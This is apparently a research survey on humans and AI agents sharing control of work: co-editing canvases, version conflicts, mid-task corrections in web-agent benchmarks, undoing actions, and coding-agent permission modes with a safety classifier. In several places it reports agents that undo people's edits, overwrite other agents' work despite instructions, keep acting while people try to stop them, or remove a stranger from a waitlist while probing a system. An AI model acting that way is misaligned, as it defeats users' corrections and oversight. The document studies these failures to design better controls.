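A user who needs to finish a table has little reason to draw connections between steps. Even AMBIPOM's participants, who were experts in language models, disliked manual editing. Some of Cocoa's participants wanted less complete plans at the start. Wang and Lu themselves warn that a detailed structure takes effort to maintain, does not suit every task and can tie exploratory work to an early idea of the problem.

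These are good reasons not to make people maintain the graph by hand, but weaker reasons not to have one, because software can record most of the dependencies as the agent works. Whenever a step reads a result, the system can record which result and which version it read. The user could keep working with a list, a document or a chat. Wang and Lu similarly propose that the same underlying description can appear as a conversation, a diagram or a timeline.

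The graph would then matter mainly when the user changed something. After the correction to the shortlist, the screen might show that one extraction and the table need updating, and that the 40 emails will not go out again. The user could accept this with a click. He, Kim and colleagues watched their participants and similarly recommended that a system preview the effects of an edit and warn about inputs and outputs that no longer match, so that people have less to check themselves.

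Automatic recording can still miss a dependency, which leaves an outdated result in the table without a warning. It can also record a dependency that does not exist, but this usually just makes the agent do some unnecessary work. For searches and summaries, it therefore makes sense to record a dependency when in doubt. Unnecessarily repeating an email or payment does real damage, so the agent should ask before repeating either.

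Many tasks do not need dependency tracking. The questions in the AMBIPOM study took about eight minutes each, and rerunning everything may be simplest for work of that length. Tracking becomes worthwhile when the steps are slow or expensive, or when a person has spent an afternoon correcting the results.

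## Cleo, a design agent that works while the human edits the same canvas

Cleo, a research prototype for web designers, keeps working while the designer moves, restyles and copies things on the same canvas. In Magentic-UI, by contrast, the agent pauses before the user takes over its browser. With Cleo, neither the designer nor the agent has to wait, but the agent must distinguish the designer's changes from its own and decide which of the designer's changes affect its task. Son and colleagues built Cleo after their first design agent failed at this.

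### Ten designers and an agent that undid their edits

The first agent worked inside Figma, a design tool whose canvas holds frames, text and shapes. A designer spoke a request and could click on an element to show what "this" meant. The agent wrote a short plan and then worked in cycles. In each cycle, it carried out operations chosen from a set of 38, such as creating a rectangle or changing a font, then compared the canvas before and after to check whether the plan was complete. It stopped when the plan was complete or after ten cycles. A small character on the canvas showed where the agent was working.

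Ten professional designers used the agent to design one section of a web page in 15 minutes and a whole page in 25. All ten said they could anticipate its next steps. Before the agent finished, five noticed that it had misread the task, and four realised that their own instructions had been unclear. One said, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening." Another saw where the opening section was heading and began collecting reference images for the next one.

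Watching also made the designers want to step in. Eight said that seeing the process made them more aware of how they wanted things done. They wanted to copy half-finished elements into their own designs, or to show the agent a change by making it. But the agent tracked changes to the canvas without separating the designer's from its own, so if a designer moved a button during a run, the agent could treat the new position as a fault and move the button back. Participants who experienced such conflicts avoided intervening and saved their ideas for the interview. Six traced their reluctance to experience with other agents, which had made them fear that a change halfway through would derail the work.

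A live view that doesn't show who made each change can therefore leave people worse off than no view at all. A designer who watches the work in progress may correct it early, lose the correction without noticing, and have to make it again, while one who sees only the finished page corrects it once.

### How Cleo separates the two authors

Cleo adds three modules to the first agent, each a language model with its own instructions.

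The first finds changes the designer made while the agent was idle. It compares the canvas at the end of one run with the canvas at the start of the next. The agent did nothing in between, so every difference is the designer's.

The second module works during a run, when both the agent and the designer may have changed the canvas. It compares the current canvas with what the agent's operations should have produced. If the agent made a button blue and the button is now green, the designer presumably recoloured it. The module then summarises the agent's actions and the designer's changes separately.

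The third decides whether the plan should change. It keeps the plan by default and is instructed to ignore minor adjustments and styling. It updates the plan only if the designer's actions conflict with the overall goal or point in a new direction. If the plan is a playful page in bright colours, nudging a heading would not change it, but repainting the finished sections in sober greys should.

Cleo's main instructions also forbid it from deleting, reverting or overriding anything the designer has changed, unless the designer explicitly asks it to. Designers can speak to Cleo during a run, and it takes the new instruction into account in its next cycle. They can also stop it with a button.

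The second module infers who made each change by elimination, so it can get this wrong. If the agent enlarges a frame and the layout pushes a neighbouring picture aside, the module might attribute the shift to the designer, and Cleo would then protect a change it had caused by accident. Changes inside nested frames are also harder to detect, because the module gets a detailed description of only the top level and has to compare images for the rest. Software that recorded the author of each change as it happened would not have to infer authorship.

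People also need to know who made each change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that shared workspaces mark the agent's edits visually, for example in colour, and show the agent as a named cursor. A designer returning from another task could then check the agent's changes without searching the whole page.

### Twelve designers and 255 requests

In the second study, 12 designers with an average of 4.2 years' experience worked with Cleo. After a warm-up, they filled an empty section of a portfolio site to match the rest, then designed a page for a start-up from scratch. They later watched clips of their sessions and explained what they had been doing and why.

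Son and colleagues divided the sessions into 255 turns, each covering the agent's complete run on one request, and coded what the designer did during each turn.

| What the designer did during the agent's run | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 70.20% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.41% |
| Worked on the canvas at the same time, on or with the agent's output | 33.73% |
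| Gave a new instruction | 26.67% |
| Stopped the run | 7.06% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a designer could watch, fix a heading and then move on to other work in one turn. In 140 turns, or 55 percent, the designer did not intervene, and in 76 of those they did not watch either. Designers often combined editing with speech, giving a spoken instruction in 45 of the 86 turns with concurrent work.

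These figures describe how people used Cleo, but they cannot show that the new modules made people more willing to step in, because nobody tried the system with the modules switched off. The first study suggests that attribution mattered, but it had different participants and tasks. The number of turns per person ranged from 12 to 33, so designers with more turns count for more in the percentages. Son and colleagues report no error rate for the attribution module and no assessment of the finished pages. Figma is also a favourable setting for shared control, because a designer can judge a picture at a glance and undo most mistakes.

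### Five kinds of concurrent work

Son and colleagues distinguish five ways designers worked on the canvas during a run. The examples below are hypothetical, and the responses partly follow the researchers' recommendations.

| Kind of action | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| In-situ co-editing | The designer adjusts the spacing in a section while the agent fills it | Keep the spacing and continue around it |
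| Opportunistic takeover | The designer builds the footer, which the agent had planned for later | Remove the footer from its remaining work |
| Demonstration-based steering | The designer rounds the corners of one button to show how all of them should look | Round the others |
| Intermediate result appropriation | The designer copies a finished icon into another design | Leave the copy alone and carry on |
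| Artifact takeover | The designer duplicates a half-built section and develops the copy separately | Finish the original and leave the copy to the designer |

By building the footer, the designer takes over a step of the plan without telling the agent. In Cocoa, the user would assign the step with a toggle, but Cleo has to notice the footer and conclude that the step is done. Its instructions are to do only what remains when the designer has completed part of the plan. It is also instructed not to delete the designer's duplicates, which an agent tidying the canvas might otherwise mistake for clutter.

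### What made designers step in

The researchers identified six triggers from the recordings and interviews. A turn could have more than one, and the examples here are again hypothetical.

| Trigger | Example | Share of turns | What the designer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idea sparked by unfinished work | A half-drawn banner suggests a better layout | 4.31% | Worked alongside |
| A need to see results early | The designer copies the first card to plan the next section | 14.51% | Worked alongside |
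| Readiness for fine detail | The layout is settled and the spacing needs care | 9.80% | Worked alongside |
| A misread task | The agent designs a photo gallery as a slideshow, but the designer wanted a grid | 10.59% | Worked alongside, instructed or stopped the agent |
| A drop in quality | The agent's text starts to overlap its pictures | 15.29% | Worked alongside, instructed or stopped the agent |
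| A new task for the agent | The designer decides the page also needs a contact form | 15.29% | Instructed or stopped the agent |

The first three triggers can occur even when the agent makes no mistake. Better models should misread fewer tasks and produce fewer overlaps, but designers would still discover some of their preferences only when they saw the work taking shape. Speed could matter more than accuracy. Son and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent finished the page in two seconds, the designer would have no time to work alongside it and would review the result instead.

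A designer's response to a trigger depended on four factors. The first was whether they knew what the agent could do. Someone who had never seen Cleo build a form might watch it struggle without stepping in, to see how well it could manage.

The second was how important their own work was. A designer absorbed in writing the main headline would leave the agent alone, while one with similarly important work might give a quick instruction. Designers edited concurrently with the agent when no other task competed for their attention. Four designers sometimes left a problem uncorrected because they were busy and fixing it seemed a burden. Concurrent work therefore often takes attention that the designer would have given to something else, so it does not always get two jobs done at once.

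Designers also intervened in whichever way was easier. They moved an element by hand when the right spacing was hard to describe, but used words for a request like "follow this reference". If they were unsure how to intervene, they tended to stop the run.

The last factor was how designers expected the agent to respond. They commented when they thought it would understand the comment, edited alongside it when they thought that would lead to a good result, and stopped it when they considered it incapable of the task.

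### What an edit means

If a designer rounds the corners of one button, they may want every button to match or this one to stand out. Even a perfect record of who made the change would not show which they want.

Cleo's instructions favour caution. The main agent must preserve the rounded button, and the module that updates the plan ignores style changes. A designer who meant the button as a demonstration might therefore end up with one round button and five square ones. If Cleo had treated every edit as a demonstration, it could have restyled five buttons that the designer liked as they were. The cautious mistake is easier to fix because the designer can say "make the others match", whereas the bolder one changes buttons the designer never touched and may not be looking at.

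A sensible agent would always keep the designer's edit, and would offer to extend it when the other elements were similar enough. It could preview the matching buttons for the designer to accept or ignore. If the designer rounded a second button by hand, the agent would have a much stronger reason to extend the change.

Other actions are just as ambiguous. Participants in the first study expected the agent to interpret copying as approval, but a designer might copy an icon because it is the only part worth saving. Son and colleagues suggest that the agent could also use the cursor. If the designer's view is centred on the agent's work and the cursor approaches an element, the agent could finish its current operation and pause before the next. Four participants wanted a more explicit signal, such as dragging the agent's character to an element to direct its attention there, or moving it away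 so that it would work elsewhere. Neither idea has been tested yet.

### Version 7 and version 8

Attribution helps an agent understand changes it has already found, but the agent can still overwrite a change that the human saves while it is thinking.

Suppose version 7 of a page has the headline "Free for 14 days", and a user asks the agent for something livelier. The agent reads version 7 and starts writing. Meanwhile, the user corrects the headline to "Free for 30 days", which creates version 8. The agent then submits "Try it free for 14 days". The software can respond in four ways.

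| Response | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | "Try it free for 14 days" becomes version 9 | The correction disappears, perhaps unnoticed |
| Refuse | The agent rereads version 8 and submits "Try it free for 30 days" | The agent has to repeat some work |
| Merge | The software combines both changes | The result may be text that neither of them intended |
| Ask | The user sees both headlines and chooses | The user has to answer a question that rereading would have settled |

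Merging works well when the user and the agent have changed different paragraphs, but it can produce nonsense when they have changed the same sentence. Editors that merge simultaneous typing usually track individual characters, so if the agent replaces the headline while the user types "30" into the old one, the merged text could read "Try it free for 14 days30". *S-Bus* (2026) recommends merging by character for additive text, such as a log that only grows, and considers letting a language model resolve conflicts afterwards. A model would probably get this headline right, but in harder cases it would again be guessing what the user meant.

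Refusing is the best default for the agent's writes because it protects the correction, and the agent can usually redo its sentence in seconds. The file-editing tool in *Orchestral AI* (2026), a framework for building agents, rejects an edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it, and prompts the agent to read the file again. The same rule would be much more irritating for people, who should not have to retype a paragraph because an agent saved first. If the user saves late, the software could accept the save and have the agent redo any of its work that was lost.

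Asking the user makes sense when rereading the page doesn't resolve a conflict. If the agent's brief came with a price sheet that lists a 14-day trial, the user's "30" could be a new decision or a slip, and the agent can't tell which from the page.

### Changes in something else the agent has read

The user might instead have corrected the trial period in a price table further down the page. A version check on the headline alone would pass because the headline has not changed. The agent would then write "14 days" in the headline and leave the page with two different trial periods.

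In STORM, a system for several coding agents in one workspace, the check therefore covers everything the agent has read. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, give each file *g* a version number that rises with every change. If *S* is the set of files an agent has read, its write is valid only if

*v*<sub>observed</sub>(*g*) = *v*<sub>current</sub>(*g*) for every *g* in *S*.

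STORM refuses a write if the file being written has changed (a direct conflict) or if another file has changed (a stale dependency). It returns the current text with a list of the outdated files, and after a direct conflict it also shows what changed. STORM then briefly reserves the file for the refused agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

The researchers tested STORM without human participants on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark of 16 code repositories, with up to four agents writing code. With STORM, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed an average of 82.5 percent of the tests per repository. They passed 65.4 percent when they were only told to stay out of one another's files, an instruction they often broke, silently overwriting each other's work. This is fairly good evidence that preventing overwriting helps, although STORM's agents also left comments explaining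 their intentions, which may account for some of the gain. With two other models, STORM scored slightly lower on this measure than a single agent (70.5 against 75.3 percent, and 63.2 against 65.2).

Such a strict rule could be unworkable while a person is editing. If the page saves every few seconds, almost everything the agent has read will soon be out of date, and its writes might never be accepted. Reserving the headline for the agent would lock the user out of it, even if only briefly.

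*CoAgent* (2026) avoids this by having the model judge whether a change to something the agent has read affects its plan. The model then redoes only the actions that relied on the old value. For example, it could ignore a new line in a log file but would have to revise a headline that used the old trial period. The model may wrongly dismiss a change that matters, so the strict check should probably remain for text the agent is about to replace, to prevent a bad judgement from erasing the user's words. A bad judgement could still leave the page inconsistent.

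### Locking the human out

*Cassette-Editor* (Zeng and Zhong, 2026) describes a video editor that prevents the user and the agent from editing at the same time. Until the agent's run ends or pauses, only the agent can change the project, and the editor blocks manual edits and undo. If the user edits during a pause, that run cannot continue. The agent must also have read the current version before it writes, so a new run has to take the user's latest changes into account.

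A lock like this is much simpler than tracking every dependency, and it suits video better than web design. Shortening one clip moves all the later clips and their titles, so two people trimming at once could easily disrupt each other, while a designer in Figma can recolour a button without affecting the gallery below it. The lock would have prevented designers from editing during the 86 turns in which they worked alongside Cleo.

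Once the agent has finished, it and the user share control more evenly. Manual and agent edits go into one history, and either side can undo the other's steps. If the user undoes a step and then makes a new edit, the editor keeps the abandoned version as a branch the user can return to.

Ordinary undo is less helpful when the user wants to reverse an earlier change but keep later ones. If a user moved a title an hour ago and has added captions since, the agent can restore the title without losing the captions by reading the title's old position and writing it into the current project. Zeng and Zhong tested four requests involving selective undo, three times each, and the agent passed all 12 trials. With a basic set of tools, it passed three. The researchers prepared the earlier edits in advance, so the tests show that an agent can work with a shared history, but not how it would handle someone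 editing at the same time.

### Whose text an agent may change

An agent can also leave the writing to people and only make suggestions. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2026) reports a study in which 14 teams (30 people) used a shared text editor for a week. Team members could create agents and give them tasks, but the agents replied only in comments, and a person decided whether to add a suggestion to the text. The researchers chose this design partly because co-authors can take an edit as criticism.

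Team members treated the agents' suggestions as shared by the whole team. Participants accepted 152 suggestions, counting those they copied to the clipboard. Of these, 88 were replies to the participant's own comments and 48 were replies to a teammate's. The other 16 came from comments that agents had added while running a task across the document. Agents left 376 such comments, and some participants found the number overwhelming.

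Anyone could change any agent's profile, which described its role and skills, but the agent's creator made 10 of the 11 updates. People readily used a colleague's agent but didn't feel entitled to alter it. One participant said, "I considered his agents to be him."

Although humans controlled every change to the text, 23 percent of participants did not feel in control of it. Most participants preferred to start the agents manually, and some worried about what an agent might do while they were away. The participants were mostly university staff and students. No team used an alternative editor for comparison, so it is unclear whether direct edits by the agents would have bothered them more.

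Suggestions delay the problem of version 7 but do not remove it. Participants accepted answers to their own comments after about two minutes on average, but answers to a teammate's comments after about an hour. If someone corrected the paragraph during that hour, replacing it with the waiting suggestion would bring back the mistake. The editor should check the version both when the agent writes a suggestion and when a person accepts it.

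The two designs can be combined if the software tracks who wrote what. An agent could freely revise its own text if nobody has edited it, but only suggest changes to text that a person has written or corrected. A request such as "shorten the whole page" would allow it to edit that text directly too. In a team, the software would also need to record which person wrote each passage, because a co-author may not agree to lose a paragraph when someone else asks to shorten the page.

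## Web agents whose users change the request halfway

A typed correction spares an agent most of the guesswork Cleo faced in interpreting a designer's edits, but the agent still has to act on it. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested whether web agents can do this. In their benchmark, InterruptBench, an agent receives a message that changes the request while it is still working on it. The best of six models did what the user finally wanted in just over half of the tasks.

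### Three ways to change a request

InterruptBench has three types of interruption. An addition supplies a requirement that the first request left out, a revision corrects a mistake, and a retraction removes a requirement. For example, an online shopper could arrive at the same final request, for the cheapest two-person tent with at least four stars, through any of the three.

| Interruption | First request | Message during the run |
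|---|---|---|
| Addition | Put the cheapest two-person tent in my basket | It needs at least four stars |
| Revision | Put the cheapest four-person tent with at least four stars in my basket | Sorry, I meant a two-person tent |
| Retraction | Put the cheapest green two-person tent with at least four stars in my basket | Any colour is fine |

If the agent has already chosen a tent, the revision makes that choice wrong. The addition makes it wrong only if the tent has too few stars, and the retraction makes it wrong only if a tent in another colour is cheaper.

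### Writing and timing the messages

Zou and colleagues started from WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 human-verified tasks on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and a shop's management system. For each of the three types of interruption, Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote every task as an incomplete or faulty request followed by a message. Together, the request and the message had to mean the same as the original task, so the researchers could reuse its answer key. The message also had to sound natural and change the correct answer.

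The researchers reviewed every scenario by hand to check that the message was necessary, but they do not report how many they rejected. The results suggest that the check was imperfect, because Opus reached the right result in 30 percent of the retraction tasks without receiving the message. In those cases, either the extra requirement made no difference or the agent ignored it.

To time the interruption, the researchers first ran the agent on the initial request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60 percent of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. If the first run took ten actions, the message arrived after the sixth.

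When a user changes the request halfway, the website's search filters stay on, its forms stay filled in and the items stay in the basket. A chatbot can respond to a correction by writing a new answer, but a web agent also has to find and change whatever it entered for the old request. Otherwise, the next page may show results for that request.

### Six models on 165 tasks

The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each model met the final request. The figures in brackets are for uninterrupted runs, in which the agent never received the message.

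| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3-235B | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

These percentages come from the paper's counts of paired runs. Two captions in its appendix swap the labels for success and failure, so the revision and retraction figures here use the main text's definitions.

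All six models made some use of the messages, especially the revisions. But in the uninterrupted runs the agent lacked information it needed, so those runs do not show how it would have done with the complete request from the start. Opus's failures in almost half the tasks therefore include ordinary trouble with websites as well as trouble with the change.

The success rate rose steeply over the first ten or so actions after the user changed the request, then levelled off. When the user added to the request, Opus succeeded in about 50 percent of tasks within ten actions and 55 percent within 30. A user who sees no sign of success after ten actions probably has little to gain by waiting longer.

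Additions changed the average number of actions by less than one, but the models wrote more. The increase ranged from 38 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Qwen to 1,699 for Haiku, a 44 percent rise over Haiku's uninterrupted runs. Haiku's increase was largest, at 2,624 tokens, in tasks where it failed both with and without the message. Retractions shortened the average run by 1.7 to 8.1 actions, presumably because the agent had one fewer condition to satisfy.

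Successful runs took little extra effort, which Zou and colleagues take as a sign that agents reuse their earlier work. That is plausible, but the uninterrupted agent was pursuing a different request, so the difference does not cleanly measure the effort added by changing course.

Occasionally an agent succeeded without the message and failed with it. This happened in one to five addition tasks per model, and in as many as ten retraction tasks for Mistral. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since the same model can behave differently between runs.

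The researchers also varied when the message arrived. Opus scored 47 percent when it came a fifth of the way through and 57 percent when it came four fifths of the way through. They conclude that smaller models do worse the later the message comes, but the declines of about five points for Sonnet and four for Qwen support this only weakly. Some of the figures must also be wrong, because three rows of results are identical for Haiku and DeepSeek, and another is identical for Qwen and Mistral.

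In a separate test, users sent up to three messages of mixed types. Opus's success rate rose from 5 percent with no messages to 42 percent with all three. Each message supplied something the task required, so the increase shows that agents can incorporate successive corrections, but it doesn't show that frequent interruptions are harmless.

### The wrong starting point

Zou and colleagues describe agents that act on old assumptions, leave the website in a state that does not match the new request, or answer the old one. Their main example combines all three failures. An agent is comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It has already searched the map for a route from downtown when the user adds that the journey should start at Randyland, a local attraction.

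In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the map's "From" field, even if it acknowledges the message. The map still shows the old route, so the agent reports the difference in travel time for the wrong journey. In the successful run, the agent replaces the starting point, has the map recalculate the routes and only then answers.

When the agent acknowledges a correction, the mistake can be harder to catch because the user has reason to think the correction worked. The final answer, a number of minutes, also looks plausible. Someone watching the browser could spot the wrong address and, in a system such as Magentic-UI, take over and correct it. The researchers do not count how often each kind of failure occurred, so it is unclear which deserves the most attention.

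### What a retraction leaves behind

The retractions in InterruptBench only loosen a request, and Zou and colleagues designed the interruptions not to invalidate the agent's progress. But people also change their minds about things an agent has already done. If the user of the online shop writes, "Forget the tent, we're borrowing one," the agent's response should depend on how far it has got.

| Where the tent is | What the agent has to do | What may remain |
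|---|---|---|
| In the search results | Stop looking | Nothing |
| In the basket | Remove it and check the other items | A lost discount on the rest of the basket |
| Ordered but not sent | Cancel the order and get confirmation | A wait for the refund |
| On its way | Arrange a return | Postage and the user's time |

If the user changes the request after the agent has placed an order, the agent needs to take a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the effects of an earlier one without erasing it. Deleting "buy a tent" from the plan does not cancel the order, so the tent will still arrive even though the plan looks right.

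How much an agent can reverse depends partly on the service it is using. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that some services can cancel a submitted request or report whether it went through, while others offer only some of these functions. Neither a refund nor a cancellation can reverse an unauthorised disclosure, such as the agent giving the user's home address to a seller.

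Some of an agent's actions affect people other than the user. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while testing what a booking system would let it do. When asked to undo this, the agent said it could not restore the person's place.

An agent should therefore work out how it could reverse an action before taking it. Magentic-UI asks the user before taking irreversible actions, and *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a finer scale of five classes, based on what someone could restore or compensate for afterwards. A user may be happy to let an agent place an order that they can cancel for free until midnight, but not an order that they can't cancel.

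To replace one item with another, an agent must remove the old one and add the new one, and agents often do only one of these. *ClawForge* (2026) tests agents that work through typed commands, and some of its tasks require them to retire an outdated record and create the correct one. Every model completed less than 17 percent of these tasks. Typically, an agent retired the old record without creating the new one, or created the new one without retiring the old one. If a shopper switched from a four-person tent to a two-person tent, the same errors could leave them with both tents or neither.

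When the user changes a purchase, the sequence of cancelling and reordering also matters. If the agent cancels the first tent before ordering the second, the second may sell out in the meantime. If it orders the second tent first and the cancellation then fails, the user may pay for both. The user may well prefer one risk to the other, so the agent should ask when either is serious.

### Newer models on similar tests

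InterruptBench tested models from 2025. The later studies use different tasks, so their scores do not directly measure progress on InterruptBench. The closest, *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested five newer models on 181 web tasks. Users added requirements, replaced them, or replaced them only if a condition was met, for example accepting an overnight flight if daytime flights cost over $150 more. The share of tasks in which a model met every requirement ranged from 28 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol to 43 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 37 percent.

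Those scores look no better than Opus 4.5's on InterruptBench, but the tasks were demanding, averaging seven requirements each. Zhang and colleagues also gave the models 30 of the tasks with the whole request stated at the start. Revealing the request in stages improved the result in 32 percent of comparisons, worsened it in 28 percent and made no difference in the rest, so interruptions were apparently not the main difficulty in these tasks. But in all 30, the user only added requirements, so the agents never had to abandon one.

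*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. Its agent shops and finds videos for someone wearing smart glasses, and receives images of what the wearer sees. In 142 tasks, the wearer changes the request. GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded in 86 percent of tasks where the wearer refined a requirement, 89 percent where they added one, 93 percent where they replaced one, and all eight where they dropped one. Kimi K2.6, a weaker model, scored between 38 and 57 percent. To pass a shopping task, the agent had to fill the basket with the right items and no extras, so it failed if it left an old item behind.

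Terra did less well when the change arrived after it had finished the first request. On the 98 tasks that Chen and colleagues tested with both timings, its success rate fell from 90 to 82 percent, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 73 to 53 percent. In most of the tasks that DeepSeek failed only when the change came later, it found a suitable new item but kept the old one. The strongest models seem to have become much better at such short tasks, but even they have more trouble when they have to undo finished work.

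### Training agents to let go of old requirements

A separate study with a nearly identical title, *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), examined conversations in which users replaced and withdrew requirements before asking for a final answer. The tasks included code, mathematics and database queries. Eight models got full marks on 58 to 64 percent of tasks when they received the final request all at once, but on only 18 to 26 percent after the hardest series of changes. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 with the changes and 0.73 in equally long control conversations where the request stayed the same, so length alone does not explain the drop.

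The researchers then had a second model keep a list of the requirements still in force and discard conclusions based on the old ones. This raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.47. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.55, still well below the 0.78 the agent scored when it received the final request directly. They also trained a smaller model to do this tracking itself, which improved its score from 0.30 to 0.46. The researchers measured these gains in conversations, so they may not carry over to websites, where the agent must also correct what is in the shopping basket.

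More thinking time may not be enough for agents to handle changing requests. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports that turning on GPT 5.1's reasoning mode brought no meaningful improvement in two tests where the requests changed.

*DynaRev* tested a simpler remedy, in which the system rewrote the original request and all later messages as a single instruction. When DeepSeek carried on in the same browser with this instruction, the average share of requirements it met rose from 65 to 72 percent, and it needed fewer steps. Resetting the browser lowered the share to 59 percent because the agent lost useful work. When correcting an agent, a user could try restating the whole request, including what no longer applies.

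### Receiving a correction and complying with it

A person can use a message box to tell an agent what to change, but the agent may not make the change. In tests by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, agents responded appropriately just after a revision in slightly over two thirds of cases. Opus 5.5 satisfied only 68 percent of the revised requirements when its first response was appropriate, compared with 63 percent when it was poor. Users therefore can't infer much about the final result from a sensible next click. One agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable but still chose a more expensive one.

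A pause button is more dependable if the software blocks the agent's actions. If the button only sends the model a request to stop, the model may not follow it, as with any other message. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* includes reported incidents in which agents kept acting while people were trying to stop them. Even a pause enforced by software only prevents further actions, and the agent may continue with the old request when the pause ends.

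An agent can also follow a correction at first and later return to the old request. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five systems that store facts for agents to use later. All five sometimes returned a policy that someone had marked as revoked, and agents acted on it. In the tent example, an agent that drops the colour requirement today might retrieve "prefers green" from memory next week and buy a green sleeping bag.

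When a user corrects a request, the agent should report what it has changed on the site in response and anything it could not reverse. A visible list of current requirements would let the user find a misunderstanding before it affected the result. The user would still need to check the shopping basket, because an agent can keep an accurate list and fail to act on it. Users should be equally cautious with coding tools that accept messages during a run.

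### What pre-written interruptions leave out

The messages in InterruptBench are always clear, correct and necessary. Real users send vague messages such as "not that one", contradict themselves or correct something that was already right, as participants in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment did when they edited good plans. An agent that obeyed every message could do well on InterruptBench and still carry out a user's mistake without questioning it. The benchmark also lacks a control message that adds nothing new. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, includes one that repeats an earlier requirement, which helps separate the effect of the interruption from that of the new information.

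Real users also interrupt for a reason. A shopper might mention star ratings because they have just seen a two-star tent, but InterruptBench sends its message 60 percent of the way through the task, whatever the page shows. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues instead waited for a particular stage of the task, such as the first search results, the message arrived on average 57 percent of the way through. But in a typical task, the earliest and latest agents received it 36 percentage points apart, so a message sent at 60 percent can reach one agent while it is still searching and another when it has almost finished.

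Users sometimes change their minds without telling the agent. In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), simulated users did this, and many failed runs ended at an earlier goal. People also edit the work themselves. *SWE-Touch* adds conflicting edits to code that an agent is working on, which lowered the average success rate by 7.7 percentage points.

A user might also interrupt with a separate errand, such as checking tomorrow's weather, and expect the agent to return to the tents afterwards. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) studies such errands in agents that navigate physical spaces, and notes that InterruptBench only changes the current request. InterruptBench's agents also keep their full history through the interruption. *ContinuityBench* varies how much of the task's history an agent has when it resumes half-finished work, which is closer to resuming a job after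 a crash or handing it to a different agent.

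## Coding agents, from plan approval to correction during the run

Coding agents combine most of the controls in the earlier cases. A developer can approve a plan, allow or refuse individual commands, send corrections while the agent works, stop it, and restore earlier versions of files. Widely used examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and GitHub Copilot. Usage data from Claude Code suggest that developers approve nearly every command, and with practice check fewer in advance but interrupt the agent more often.

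### Adding a second delivery address

Suppose an online shop stores one delivery address per customer, and its developer asks a coding agent to allow several. The agent has to create a database table for addresses, copy the existing addresses into it, change the five files that read an address, and run the tests. It then has to push the change (upload it to the team's shared repository).

In plan mode, a coding agent reads the code and proposes a plan before it edits anything. Here the plan might end with deleting the old address column once the data is in the new table. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to take a single action. Users probably read plans more carefully, but a first plan for a loosely worded task also often needs changes,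 while most commands are routine. Anthropic does not report whether the rejected plans were faulty or whether the new ones were better. In the Plan-Then-Execute experiment, participants made several good plans worse.

Plan mode is also less restrictive than it may appear. According to Anthropic's documentation, when automated approval is available in Claude Code, a classifier judges some of the tool calls made in plan mode. Claude Code normally never approves writes to certain protected paths automatically, but it can do so in plan-mode sessions where the user also has the option to turn off permission checks. A developer who wants a firm limit can add a deny rule, which blocks a tool in every mode.

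### Who reads the permission requests

Once the developer accepts the plan, the agent starts editing files and running commands. In Claude Code's manual mode, it asks before each action. Another mode accepts file edits automatically, and a bypass mode approves almost everything. In a terminal, the developer can switch modes during a session by pressing Shift+Tab.

The address change could produce dozens of permission requests. Users approve 97 percent of such requests, which would be reasonable if they read each one and found it safe. To test whether they do, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in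 a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose and may have been less careful than at work. But many developers avoid approval requests in real projects too. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had used the bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can run programs and delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

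One alternative is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage an agent can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. Auto mode instead has a classifier check each action and block those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's environment. After a block, Claude looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

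The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the tester study. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused. This is good evidence that the classifier catches obviously dangerous commands better than a bored tester does. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because a model graded the harm and users were not randomly assigned to manual approval or auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

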